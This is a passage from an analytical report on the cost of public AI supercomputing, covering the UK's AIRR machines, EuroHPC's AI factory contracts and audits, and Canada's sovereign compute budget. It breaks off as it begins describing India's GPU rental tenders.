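Dawn is much smaller than Isambard-AI, with 1,024 Intel chips. In November 2023, UKRI announced that Dawn would be fully operational by the end of the year. According to a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), it was still not open to the public in July 2024, when early users had access to around 400 chips. In April 2026, each machine had the same number of chips as when the AIRR launched in July 2025.

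The UK government has since announced £36 million for newer AMD chips at the Cambridge site (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026), and the University of Cambridge has launched the resulting machine, Zenith. The announcement doesn't include a chip count, so the £36 million can't be converted into a price per chip.

The larger promise is to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops", for over £1 billion. If the target, like the current 21, is an 8-bit speed with sparsity, it is equivalent to:

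420 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (3.958 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 106,000 H100-equivalents

About 101,000 of these would be new. At £1 billion, each would cost about £9,900, less than a quarter of what Isambard-AI cost per chip. Prices could fall that far, since a price that halves every two years falls to a quarter in four. But the plan depends on such a fall, and would need a larger one if the £1 billion also has to cover running costs.

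DSIT doesn't state the numerical precision for its target. The latest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at least twice as fast as with 8-bit ones. If officials counted the new machines at 4 bits and the old one at 8, they could meet the target with half the hardware or less.

Most of the money now has a purpose. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes a £750 million AIRR supercomputer that would combine ordinary AI chips with specialized hardware for inference (running finished models). DSIT expects to divide the budget like this:

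- £150 million for novel inference hardware, under an advance commitment to buy it
- £250 million for further specialized hardware
- £350 million for established hardware, the data center and its infrastructure.

Operating costs may be extra. The machine is due to start in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts and reach 20–30 megawatts in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT was still looking for a host in the summer of 2026, with responses due by August 10. It has also planned a cloud computing contract worth £250 million including VAT, which would run from June 2026 to March 2029. The machine and the cloud contract together come to £1 billion, but only part of that would buy chips like Isambard-AI's. At £41,300 per chip, the £350 million for established hardware and the data center would pay for about 8,500.

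### Why the Edinburgh machine was announced twice

This £750 million is easy to confuse with the "up to £750 million" for a separate national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The Edinburgh machine will mainly serve scientific modeling and simulation but will also run AI work.

The Conservative government announced an earlier, £800 million version in October 2023. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved it, along with £500 million for the AIRR, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said its budget had never included the money. The university had already spent £31 million on a building. Kyle later said the project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). The Conservatives replied that the department had been on course to underspend its budget.

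The same government kept the AIRR's first £300 million. According to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*, officials said this money was already in place and had been distributed. By then the University of Bristol had a contract with HPE and a working first phase. Both projects came from the same ministers within a few weeks of each other, so the stage each had reached in the budget process explains their different outcomes better than party politics does.

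An announced figure can therefore be unreliable even when a minister presents it as a commitment. Before using one in a costing, it is worth checking that a finance ministry has allocated the money and that a supplier has signed a contract. The risk is greater with a joint facility, because each member's pledge needs approval in a national budget and could be dropped after an election. A pledge that no parliament has funded should not count toward the purchase of chips.

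Even a funded sum can be a poor guide to a machine's price. The government revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 at up to £750 million. Four months later, UKRI (2025) estimated the budget for the supercomputer itself at £300–330 million including VAT, or 40–44% of that maximum. Dividing £750 million by the number of chips would therefore overstate the hardware price per chip by a factor of more than two.

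The builders had completed the steel frame by September 2026, and the enlarged computer room will have 24 megawatts available for the machine, according to EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing center. Isambard-AI cost £45 million per megawatt. At that rate, £330 million would buy a machine of only about 7 megawatts, so the room may be intended to outlast its first machine.

The purchase has only just begun. EPCC expects to learn the winning supplier in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028, though DSIT had promised 2027 in its roadmap. The current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, was due to close in November 2026, leaving a gap of more than a year. UKRI (2026) exempted the Edinburgh contract from the usual procurement law in July 2026, citing guidance on national security, so the public may never see a contract notice like the one that gives HPE's price for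 Isambard-AI.

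## Splitting one machine's bill between governments: the EuroHPC AI factories

EuroHPC has published the price of every machine it has ordered for its AI factories. By the end of August 2026 it had signed six contracts worth a total of €971 million. The governments behind the machines have also had to agree on who owns a shared machine and how to divide its time and its bills, which Britain, as a single buyer, never had to negotiate.

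### How EuroHPC shares a machine

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is a separate legal entity, set up in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, the participating states and three private members that represent industry, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). Under its founding regulation (EUR-Lex), the EU contributes up to €3.08 billion from its 2021–2027 budget if the participating states at least match this.

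EuroHPC either owns a machine outright or shares ownership with participating states or private partners. A "hosting entity", usually an existing supercomputing center, houses and runs the machine. EuroHPC owns LUMI-AI, the Finnish machine, and a consortium of six countries hosts it, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. In Stuttgart, the university's computing center, HLRS, has signed an agreement to host and operate HammerHAI for EuroHPC. EuroHPC can later transfer ownership to the host, or sell or scrap the machine. Under the regulation, the total cost of ownership covers only the period before the transfer, sale or scrapping, so it excludes anything the host spends on running the machine afterward.

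EuroHPC pays half of each of the six contracts with money from Digital Europe, the EU's program for digital infrastructure. The host country pays the other half, alone or with partners. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the German research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg pay that half for HammerHAI, and the Swedish Research Council pays it for Mimer, a machine in Linköping.

When several countries split the national half of the cost, their contributions can be very unequal. Spain, Portugal and Türkiye are paying half of a €129 million upgrade to the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities* (2026). Ara's *Barcelona, AI factory* (2026) puts the Spanish and Catalan governments' share at €60 million, which leaves about €4.5 million for Portugal and Türkiye together. Romania belongs to the same AI factory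 but isn't among the countries paying for the machine.

EuroHPC and the host's side each allocate computing time in proportion to what they invested, so an even split gives them half each. HammerHAI's 860 chips provide about 7.5 million chip-hours a year, which leaves each side about 3.8 million to allocate. EuroHPC distributes its half through calls open to users anywhere in the participating states, and access is free for eligible users. Applicants wait two weeks for a small test allocation, about a month for a scientific AI project and up to six months for the largest projects. Companies apply through a separate track with three sizes of award.

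Norway's stake in LUMI-AI shows what a small partner pays and gets. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), from the company that runs Norway's national supercomputers, reports a contribution of €20.4 million for "just over 3 per cent of the machine". The hardware contract is worth €387.8 million, and 3% of that would be less than €12 million. The numbers only fit if the share is measured against the budget of the whole AI factory, which is over €612 million:

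€20.4 million ÷ €612 million ≈ 3.3%

Norway therefore pays about €6.1 million for each percent of a machine whose hardware costs €3.9 million per percent. The difference goes to the rest of the factory, which includes a service center and a small quantum computer. A government that estimated its contribution from the hardware price alone would underestimate it by more than a third. The deal still looks good for Norway. According to Sigma2, Norway's share provides more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer, and Norwegian users can also apply for time from EuroHPC's half.

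### Who pays to run it

The contracts include maintenance but not electricity or the host's staff. The hosting entity initially pays those costs, and the participating states can report what they contribute towards them as in-kind payments to EuroHPC. By the end of 2024, the states had reported €51.9 million in such payments for machines from the previous EU budget period, according to the European Court of Auditors. EU institutions have disagreed about how much the EU should pay. In 2021 the European Parliament wanted the EU to cover up to half of both the purchase and operating costs of mid-range supercomputers, whereas the Commission had proposed 35% of the purchase cost, according to Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation.

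The sums are large enough to matter. IT4LIA, the new machine in Bologna, will have over 8,000 chips. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of storage, networking and cooling, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, then the yearly bill is:

8,000 × 1.5 kW × 8,760 hours × €0.15 ≈ €16 million

That is more than 5% of the purchase price every year, excluding the cost of operators and user-support specialists. Both inputs are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to them.

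### The six contracts

| Machine and location | Contract | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI, Kajaani (Finland) | €387.8 million | not announced | unknown |
| IT4LIA, Bologna (Italy) | €290 million | over 8,000 | at most €36,300 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona (Spain) | €128.8 million | not announced | unknown |
| MeluXina-AI, Bissen and Bettembourg (Luxembourg) | €80 million | 1,008 | €79,400 |
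| HammerHAI, Stuttgart (Germany) | €55 million | 860 | €64,000 |
| Mimer, Linköping (Sweden) | €29.8 million | 400 | €74,400 |

The chip counts for IT4LIA and Mimer come from NVIDIA (2026), the count for MeluXina-AI from EuroHPC JU (2026), and the count for HammerHAI from EuroHPC JU's page on the German AI factories. All four machines use Nvidia's GB200 NVL4 design, with four Blackwell GPUs and two CPUs per node.

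Each price covers "acquisition, delivery, installation, and maintenance", as EuroHPC JU (2026) puts it for IT4LIA. The HammerHAI purchase includes 10 petabytes of storage, two fast networks and a few European-made inference chips. None of the prices includes a building. HammerHAI will move into new premises when they are ready, according to HLRS's *HammerHAI*, and LUMI-AI will be housed in a new data center. Others will pay for both buildings.

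The maintenance periods differ. The IT4LIA contract runs for 72 months, according to TED's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), the award notice in the EU's procurement journal. In Barcelona, according to Fujitsu's *Fsas Technologies and Telefónica to Install the MareNostrum 5 Expansion* (2026), the suppliers provide support and operational services only through July 2029, less than three and a half years after the contract. Keeping that machine for six years would require another maintenance contract.

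According to the IT4LIA notice, EuroHPC estimated the contract at exactly €290 million without VAT, received five bids and awarded it for the same amount. Bidders were probably competing over how much hardware they would supply for a fixed sum, which would explain the round figure. In a tender like this, stronger competition gets the buyer more chips rather than a lower total price, so the price per chip is a much better guide to the market than the total.

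### Why the price per chip varies so much

E4, an Italian computer firm, and Dell are supplying both IT4LIA in Bologna and MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg. EuroHPC signed the two contracts three months apart for the same type of node, but it is paying more than twice as much per chip for MeluXina-AI as for IT4LIA.

Size accounts for part of this. Storage, software, installation and the supplier's engineering don't shrink in proportion to the machine. A straight line through the smallest and largest of the four contracts with known chip counts, Mimer and IT4LIA, gives:

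price ≈ €16 million + €34,000 × number of chips

On this line, HammerHAI should cost about €45 million and MeluXina-AI about €51 million, but the actual contracts are €10 million and €29 million higher. HammerHAI's excess may not be real, because its director, Koller, has put the hardware investment at €50 million and announced an expansion for the second quarter of 2027. If the €55 million budget also pays for that expansion, the final machine will have more than 860 chips and cost less per chip. MeluXina-AI is spread over two sites and has to keep many customers' data apart, which would raise its costs, though hardly by €29 million. Prices may also have risen between the two tenders. With only four data points, the line is only a rough guide, but it is a better one for a small machine than IT4LIA's €36,300 per chip.

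That low figure is close to what the University of Bristol paid per chip for Isambard-AI before tax, and Blackwell chips are much faster than the ones it bought.

Extending an existing machine can be cheaper still. In May 2025 EuroHPC ordered LISA, a 166-server AI section for the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025). NVIDIA says LISA has 1,328 GPUs, and the news digest Briefly values the contract at €28.2 million in *EuroHPC awards contract for Leonardo super's AI upgrade*. That is about €21,000 per chip, less than a third of the price per chip in Linköping, where the purchase was of similar value. LISA is not one of the six AI factory contracts, and its servers have a different design.

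Chip counts for the remaining two machines can only be estimated from their speeds. Nvidia gives IT4LIA a "training" speed of 82 exaflops and an "inference" speed of 164, or roughly 10 and 20 petaflops per chip. These match the Blackwell chip's speeds at 8 and 4 bits, both with sparsity. The MareNostrum 5 upgrade has a training speed of about 20 exaflops, which at 10 petaflops per chip implies some 2,000 chips at €64,000 each. The upgrade combines two kinds of server, so the true number could be somewhat different. For LUMI-AI, EuroHPC JU (2026) promises ten times the AI capacity of the present LUMI, using AMD chips, but doesn't state the precision, so we can't make a useful estimate.

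EuroHPC quotes its headline speeds at 4-bit precision. MeluXina-AI's "over 20 exaflops" would be about 10 at 8-bit precision, which is the basis for Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops.

The machines are also smaller than the program's slogans suggest. EuroHPC expects the largest AI factories to have around 25,000 advanced chips each. It advertises over 20,000 GPUs for the factory in Bologna, but most of those belong to Leonardo, a supercomputer that opened in 2022. The European Commission conceded, when it proposed larger facilities, that even a factory with 25,000 advanced chips would be suitable only for "middle-range AI models".

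Two of the six contracts, LUMI-AI and Mimer, went to the French manufacturer Bull. France bought the company from Atos in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, and both contracts came after the purchase. A participating state owns the firm that won 43% of the money. Nothing suggests that this influenced the awards, but a joint facility in which a member owns a supplier would need conflict-of-interest rules.

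### What the €1.5 billion and the €2.6 billion pay for

The first seven AI factories, which EuroHPC selected in December 2024, represent an investment of €1.5 billion in EU and national money, according to Data Center Dynamics. The six contracts account for €971 million of it. (The seventh factory, in Athens, works with Daedalus, a supercomputer that EuroHPC was already buying.)

The auditors' report makes it possible to trace the rest. EuroHPC awarded the seven factories about €653 million from Digital Europe and €112 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. With equal national contributions, the total is:

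2 × (€653 million + €112 million) = €1,530 million

Digital Europe pays for investments such as supercomputers, and Horizon Europe pays for research and innovation grants. If the €112 million went mainly to services, around €224 million, or 15% of the total, is for helping users, and €1,306 million is for investment. The signed contracts account for all but about €335 million of the investment money. Some of the remainder probably covers operating costs and the experimental platforms in Finland and Spain.

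| Part of the €1,530 million | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six signed hardware contracts | €971 million | 63% |
| Other investment | €335 million | 22% |
| Horizon Europe money and its national match | €224 million | 15% |

Two individual factories have similar proportions, with the hardware contract making up 63% of the whole budget in Finland and 67% in Italy. The Italian share is based on a total investment of about €430 million, reported by AI4I (2024), an Italian research institute that takes part in IT4LIA. At the rate estimated above, six years of electricity would take about €95 million of the remaining €140 million in Italy and leave €45 million for services, though the partners may have divided the money quite differently.

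The services are advice, training, data preparation and help moving software onto a supercomputer. They can be valuable to a small company that has never used one, and Mimer's staff had supported more than 200 European companies by the time EuroHPC ordered the machine. But they don't add computing capacity, so dividing €1.5 billion by the number of chips would overstate the hardware price by more than half.

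The larger total of over €2.6 billion covers all 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which give companies and researchers remote access to a factory's machine in another country. EU Reporter's *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its ‘AI Continent' ambition* attributes over €500 million of it to the last six factories. Subtracting that and the first €1.5 billion leaves about €600 million for the six factories of the second round and the antennas. If hardware again takes 63%, about €1.6 billion of the €2.6 billion would go to machines. Hardware's share is likely to be lower, because the antennas mainly provide access and support.

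EuroHPC plans 15 new machines and one major upgrade. In August 2026 it described LUMI-AI as its sixth AI factory contract, and all six contracts belong to the first round, so ten of the new machines still had no supplier.

EuroHPC cites a figure of around €10 billion for supercomputing and AI factories between 2021 and 2027, which also covers large scientific machines such as JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU (2026) has invited bids for a €25 million project to coordinate the factories and antennas, with all of the money going to services, data and networking between the sites.

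### Delays

EUbusiness reported in December 2024 that the first machines would be in place in 2025–2026. The purchases have taken longer.

| Machine | Tender opened | Contract announced | Months between | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HammerHAI | April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 | second half of 2026 |
| Mimer | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 | installation from 2026 |
| LUMI-AI | May 2025 | August 2026 | 15 | second half of 2027 |
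| MareNostrum 5 upgrade | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 | installation from early 2026 |
| IT4LIA | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 | originally early 2026 |
| MeluXina-AI | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | installation from fall 2026 |

LUMI-AI will certainly miss the original date, and MeluXina-AI probably will too. EuroHPC had expected the new machine in Bologna from the beginning of 2026 but signed the contract only in April. The tenders caused only part of the delay, since EuroHPC didn't invite bids until ten months after choosing Bologna and fourteen months after choosing Luxembourg.

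Bristol went from tender to contract in about two months with a single bidder, while EuroHPC took six months over IT4LIA and had five bids to compare. A buyer with a fixed budget can also benefit from waiting, because a later contract can buy newer chips. LUMI-AI, for example, will use a generation that was not on sale when Finland won its bid. The disadvantage falls on users, because the factories have been open since April 2025 but offer their services on older machines until the new ones arrive.

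### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors approved EuroHPC's accounts for 2024 and found its payments legal and regular. Its criticism is mostly about slow spending.

In 2024 EuroHPC committed only 22% of its Digital Europe budget for investment, down from 89% the year before, and paid out 19%. The auditors attribute this to the AI factories, because EuroHPC had moved its resources to the new program and canceled other planned investments or postponed them to 2025–2027. Its unspent cash grew to €905 million by the end of the year. A staff shortage probably contributed, since 14 of the 39 posts EuroHPC was supposed to have added by the end of 2023 were still vacant a year later. Fully staffed, it would have 54 people for a program of around €7 billion, or about €130 million per person.

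National contributions are also behind, at least in the accounts. By the end of 2024, the EU had provided 29% of its contribution for 2021–2027 and the participating states 5% of theirs. The 5% figure exaggerates the shortfall because it excludes money that states pay directly to contractors, and under the previous budget states reported their spending only once projects were complete. A partner in 2024 therefore could not have used these accounts to check whether the others were paying their share.

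The private members had contributed €2.8 million toward a target of €900 million. The auditors blame the rules, which allow companies to contribute only to a small class of innovation grants and exclude them from buying supercomputers. The auditors made the same criticism in earlier years and consider the target unachievable unless it or the rules change.

The most serious warning is about a supplier that the auditors don't name. EuroHPC had paid it advances, the company's financial difficulties had become public, and EuroHPC estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million, more than the price of MeluXina-AI. A buyer who pays in advance risks losing the money if the manufacturer fails, so a joint facility should ask for a bank guarantee or pay on delivery.

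EuroHPC told the auditors that payments on older research grants had fallen to 27% of the budget because it was late in checking the beneficiaries' reports, and that it had moved those payments to 2025. It has also introduced weighted scoring for job applicants and tested new plans for continuing its operations after a disaster. The auditors closed the points on recruitment and disaster planning but left open those on vacant posts, low spending and the cash surplus.

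### The gigafactory tender

EuroHPC's next program is much larger and works differently: companies own the machines and governments buy time on them. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Each would have more than 100,000 chips and cost €4–5 billion, according to slides EuroHPC presented in March. It hopes for over €20 billion of private money. A state that hosts a site must at least match the EU's contribution, which is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, according to EuroHPC JU's pre-tender guidance for governments. If each contributed 17%, public money would cover 34%, or about €10 billion alongside €20 billion of private investment. In return the EU and the states would receive a percentage of the computing capacity for five years, whether they pay up front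 or in installments. Bids were due by November 12, 2026, and EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months of that. Most of the public share depends on the next EU budget, which begins in 2028.

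## Setting a budget before the hardware is chosen: Canada's sovereign compute strategy

Canada set aside money for a public AI supercomputer in April 2024, but by the end of October 2026 it had not announced who would build it. Its figures are program budgets, with no contract or design behind them yet. The *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ* from ISED, the federal industry department, explains that the federal budgets of 2024 and 2025 set the C$890 million on offer.

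### Where the C$2 billion goes

The Canadian government launched its compute strategy in December 2024 and divided the strategy's funding into three parts (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024).

| Part | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | up to C$700 million | new or larger commercial data centers |
| Public infrastructure | up to C$1 billion | a supercomputer, a smaller secure facility and upgrades to existing machines |
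| AI Compute Access Fund | up to C$300 million | help for small and medium-sized firms buying computing time |

Only the second part buys computers for public use. The C$700 million comes from a federal fund that typically offers repayable financing for part of a project's cost (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer*). In return, data center companies must set aside significant capacity for Canadian firms at reasonable prices. The data centers will cost far more than C$700 million in total, but the final cost to the public will be well below that amount if the companies repay the money. The Access Fund pays for hours on machines that others own, so it adds no public equipment.

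Up to C$200 million of the C$1 billion is for expanding existing public systems while the new supercomputer is being built. The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists C$85 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a nonprofit that pools universities' computing power; C$60 million for the national AI institutes; and C$30 million for a health project. It puts the supercomputer's cost at C$705 million. That leaves at most C$95 million for the secure facility, which two federal agencies will set up for research that includes national security work.

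### Why other sources give other totals

The C$2.4 billion figure covers more than computing. In April 2024, the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced the C$2 billion for computing and about C$400 million for other measures, such as AI adoption by businesses, retraining for workers and a new AI safety institute. Two years later, BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* gave C$2.4 billion as the size of the compute strategy, which is 20% too high.

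Budget 2025 provided C$925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure. According to MobileSyrup, C$800 million of this came from money already set aside in 2024, so only C$125.6 million was new. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, likewise found that almost 90% of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. In a question recorded by the Senate of Canada, a senator described the 2025 money as "another $1 billion" on top of the original C$2 billion, but adding the two sums counts C$800 million twice.

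The C$800 million equals the C$1 billion minus the C$200 million for existing systems, so it probably combines the C$705 million for the supercomputer with the C$95 million for the secure facility. The OECD entry still listed C$705 million in July 2026, eight months after the budget replaced that figure.

ISED will pay at most C$890 million over seven years to build and run the supercomputer. The Budget 2025 figure is C$925.6 million over five years. Because the two sums cover different periods, the C$35.6 million difference between them isn't the budget for everything else.

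In November 2026 the government added C$700 million to the Access Fund, bringing it to C$1 billion, according to *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026). If the whole increase is new money, the strategy now totals about C$2.8 billion. But the increase equals the amount for commercial data centers, so given the double counting in 2025, it is worth checking whether the money was transferred from there before adding it to the total.

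### A call without a minimum size

ISED opened applications for the supercomputer on April 15, 2026. The C$890 million budget covers the seven fiscal years from 2026–27 to 2032–33. The call doesn't specify a number of chips or a minimum speed, and ISED's *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026), a set of slides for applicants, gives "fluctuating costs" as the reason. One scoring criterion in the program guide refers to a "minimum deployment threshold", but the guide doesn't define it.

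ISED encourages applicants to "maximize the number of advanced GPUs" within the budget. Technical execution makes up 60% of the score and national priorities 40%, and the number of GPUs a design can support counts in both parts. Bidders therefore compete on how much hardware they can offer for a fixed sum, as they probably did for IT4LIA in Bologna. But counting chips favors many cheaper ones over fewer fast ones. ISED also asks for expected performance and benchmark results, which should limit the problem, but a joint facility would do better to score bids on measured speed from the start.

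Speed of delivery matters almost as much. Applicants must show how they could offer significant service within about 18 months of signing an agreement, and they score better if they already have supply contracts or guaranteed chip allocations. They also need evidence of a power supply. They may lease equipment or spread it over several sites. Applicants need a special justification and separate approval to get funding for land and buildings.

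Applicants must plan to work with the provider of the separate "service layer", which covers the help desk, consulting and data services, but they may not include its costs in their budgets. The C$890 million therefore covers a working machine and its system administrators but not the service layer, which has a separate budget that ISED has not announced.

The money also does not cover the machine's whole life. ISED expects applicants to plan for operating it after the funding ends, using other grants or income from paying users. The operator may sell computing time to companies if it reinvests the proceeds, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026). ISED also expects applicants to seek money from provinces, cities and private investors, though it sets no fixed share. The finished machine could therefore be larger than C$890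 million alone would buy.

### Who may apply and who must be in control

Only Canadian nonprofits and post-secondary institutions can lead an application. Companies can join as partners. Applicants must also meet a sovereignty test before ISED scores the rest of their proposal:

- Canadian entities must own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract.
- Canadian institutions must decide who uses the machine and for what.
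- The operator must have enough expertise and audit rights to check changes to foreign software and firmware.

The rules allow some foreign involvement. Chips can come from abroad, and applicants need only "prioritize" keeping data in Canada. The law firm Torys points out in *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) that safeguards must "limit" cases in which a foreign party could cut off access, which falls short of a ban on foreign participation.

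For a joint facility, the hardest of Canada's rules to meet is ISED's requirement that control over access not rest with foreign vendors or governments. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time on the machines it pays for, wherever they are. A Canadian operator could give time to foreign researchers, but a foreign government that paid for a third of the machine could hardly be guaranteed a third of the votes on its use. Countries with rules like Canada's could link their national machines more easily than they could own one together.

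### After the deadline

Applications were due by June 1 and ISED had expected to notify the winner in the fall, but at the end of October the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the announcement would come "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). ISED doesn't publish the names of applicants. Before the deadline, Simon Fraser University and Queen's University had announced a joint plan for a national supercomputer, and the Digital Research Alliance had expressed interest. Simon Fraser launched a machine called Fir in September 2025 with C$80 million of public money. Fir ranked 78th in the world that November, and none of the top 50 was in Canada.

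Canada has joined EuroHPC while it waits for its own machine. Its researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER in Germany, and Solomon told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to adding its new supercomputer to the European network.

The government has also moved toward guarantees for private data centers. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* that it would not yet commit significant sums to such projects in 2025. Budget 2026, published in November, promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing. The government plans to use backstops (guarantees in case other buyers drop out) and offtake agreements (promises to buy capacity in advance). Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data center capacity today, according to Nichols (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign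 AI compute pledge*.

Because capacity is scarce, subsidies from the larger Access Fund may mostly raise prices until someone builds more data centers. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told the same outlet that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". The guarantees are meant to solve this shortage. A guarantee costs the government little if buyers turn up and a great deal if they don't, so the 500 megawatts have no fixed cost to compare with the C$890 million.

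### How many chips could C$890 million buy?

A rough answer needs two assumptions, one about the share of the money that goes to equipment and one about the price of an installed chip. With the NAIRR Task Force's ceiling for operating costs, 20% of the purchase price per year, seven years of operation would leave:

purchase share = 1 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 42%

C$890 million × 42% ≈ C$370 million

The EuroHPC contracts provide recent prices for chips with their servers, network, storage and installation. IT4LIA, the largest machine with a known chip count, costs at most €36,300 per chip. MeluXina-AI, the most recent one, costs €79,400. At C$1.60 to the euro, these come to about C$58,000 and C$127,000:

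high case: C$370 million ÷ C$58,000 ≈ 6,400 chips

low case: C$370 million ÷ C$127,000 ≈ 2,900 chips

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, but the Blackwell chips in the two European machines are about 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

The estimate probably overstates operating costs, because the machine will not run for all seven fiscal years of funding. If ISED signs an agreement in early 2027 and the machine opens 18 months later, it will have about four and a half years of service before the funding ends in March 2033. The yearly cost may also be lower than 20%, because the European prices already include maintenance and the service layer will pay for user support.

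| Operating cost assumed | Left for equipment | Chips at C$127,000 | Chips at C$58,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year for 7 years | C$370 million | 2,900 | 6,400 |
| 20% a year for 4.5 years | C$468 million | 3,700 | 8,100 |
| 10% a year for 4.5 years | C$614 million | 4,800 | 10,600 |

A new building, which the European prices leave out, would instead reduce the number of chips the budget could buy. If it took a third of the capital cost, which Epoch AI finds typical, every chip count in the table would fall by a third. The lower price per chip is the more natural starting point for a machine of this size, since fixed costs make up a smaller share of the total. But ISED warned applicants of "significant price increases" for the latest GPUs, and IT4LIA's price dates from a tender that opened in October 2025.

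The 20% in the program guide is different from the Task Force's. It is the most that ISED will allow for "operational expenditures", which it will usually limit to 15%. The limit seems to apply to the funding as a whole rather than to each year. Most of the listed items are overheads such as management fees, insurance and audits, but the list also includes rent and utilities. Electricity should still fit under the limit. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip and an assumed 10 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, 6,400 chips would use about C$8 million of power a year, while 15% of C$890 million is C$134 million.

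Those 6,400 chips would draw less than 10 megawatts. The government now wants to secure more than fifty times that capacity for companies.

### What a budget tells a planner, and what delay does to it

The Canadian figure shows how much the government of one mid-sized rich country is willing to pay for a national machine, and over what period, but not how much a given amount of computing costs. The chip counts above are derived from European prices, so dividing C$890 million by them would only give back those prices, mixed with the assumptions about operating costs. Canada will provide its own price data once the chosen operator signs a hardware contract, if the amount and the number of chips are published.

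The government's willingness to pay this sum is conditional. ISED tells applicants that the call creates no obligation to fund anyone until Parliament has approved the money and both sides have signed an agreement.

What a fixed sum buys also depends on when it is spent. Before tax, EuroHPC paid about as much per chip for IT4LIA in April 2026 as the University of Bristol had for Isambard-AI in November 2023, and got much faster chips. At that rate of improvement, money announced in April 2024 and spent in early 2027 would buy about three times as much computing as it would have when announced. Two contracts are weak evidence for a trend, particularly since the Isambard-AI contract included a data center.

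Prices can also rise before the hardware is ordered. Supplier quotes in the Canadian applications will be at least seven months old when ISED names the winner. If chip prices rise by half before the order, the same budget buys a third fewer chips, and the operator must either find more funding or buy a smaller machine. A joint facility that needs every member's approval could easily take longer than Canada has. It could ask bidders to hold their prices until a fixed date, or state its goal as an amount of computing and update the cost estimate just before the order.

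Waiting also hurts users. The new machine is scheduled to open in the second half of 2028, more than four years after the announcement, and the frontier clusters people will compare it with are growing in the meantime.

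## Renting chips by tender: the India AI Mission

Canada has a budget but no prices yet, while India has published hourly prices for more than fifty combinations of chip type and server size. The prices come from tenders under the IndiaAI Mission, in which the state buys no chips but subsidizes approved users who rent them from private companies. (The machine that the government has ordered for a state data center in Delhi is a separate purchase.)

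Dollar amounts below assume 90 rupees to the dollar. Indian budgets are in crore, and one crore is 10 million.

### From bid to bill

IndiaAI, the unit of the electronics ministry that runs the mission, invited the first bids in August 2024. Nineteen companies bid and ten passed the technical review, according to MeitY. A tender and the rentals that follow from it work like this:

1. Each bidder quotes an hourly price for every chip type and server size it offers, on demand and for one, six and twelve months.
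2. The lowest quote becomes the L1 price, which other bidders must match to join the panel of suppliers for that type.
3. Users apply through an online portal. IndiaAI approves requests for less than 5,000 chip-hours automatically, and a committee decides on larger ones once a month.
4. The L1 bidder fills orders first. If it runs out of chips, the next-lowest bidder gets the order, according to Convergence Now.
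5. The user pays the supplier, and the government covers up to 40% of the cost.

The automatic limit is fairly generous for small projects, since 5,000 chip-hours would run an eight-chip server for 26 days. Selected developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) get a 100% subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

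The matching rule lets a small company set the price for a large one. In the first round, E2E Networks had the lowest bid for the H100 and committed 700 of them. Yotta, with 8,192, was next in line, according to CIO Insider. *Yotta to offer 15% discount on GPUs to match L1 offer* (Grover, 2025) reported that Yotta planned to cut its quote by about 15% to match E2E. In the second round, Cyfuture set an even lower H100 price, although IndiaAI's list of suppliers shows it with only 168 H100s. A joint facility that needs thousands of chips should not assume it could rent them all at the lowest bidder's price.

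### The L1 prices

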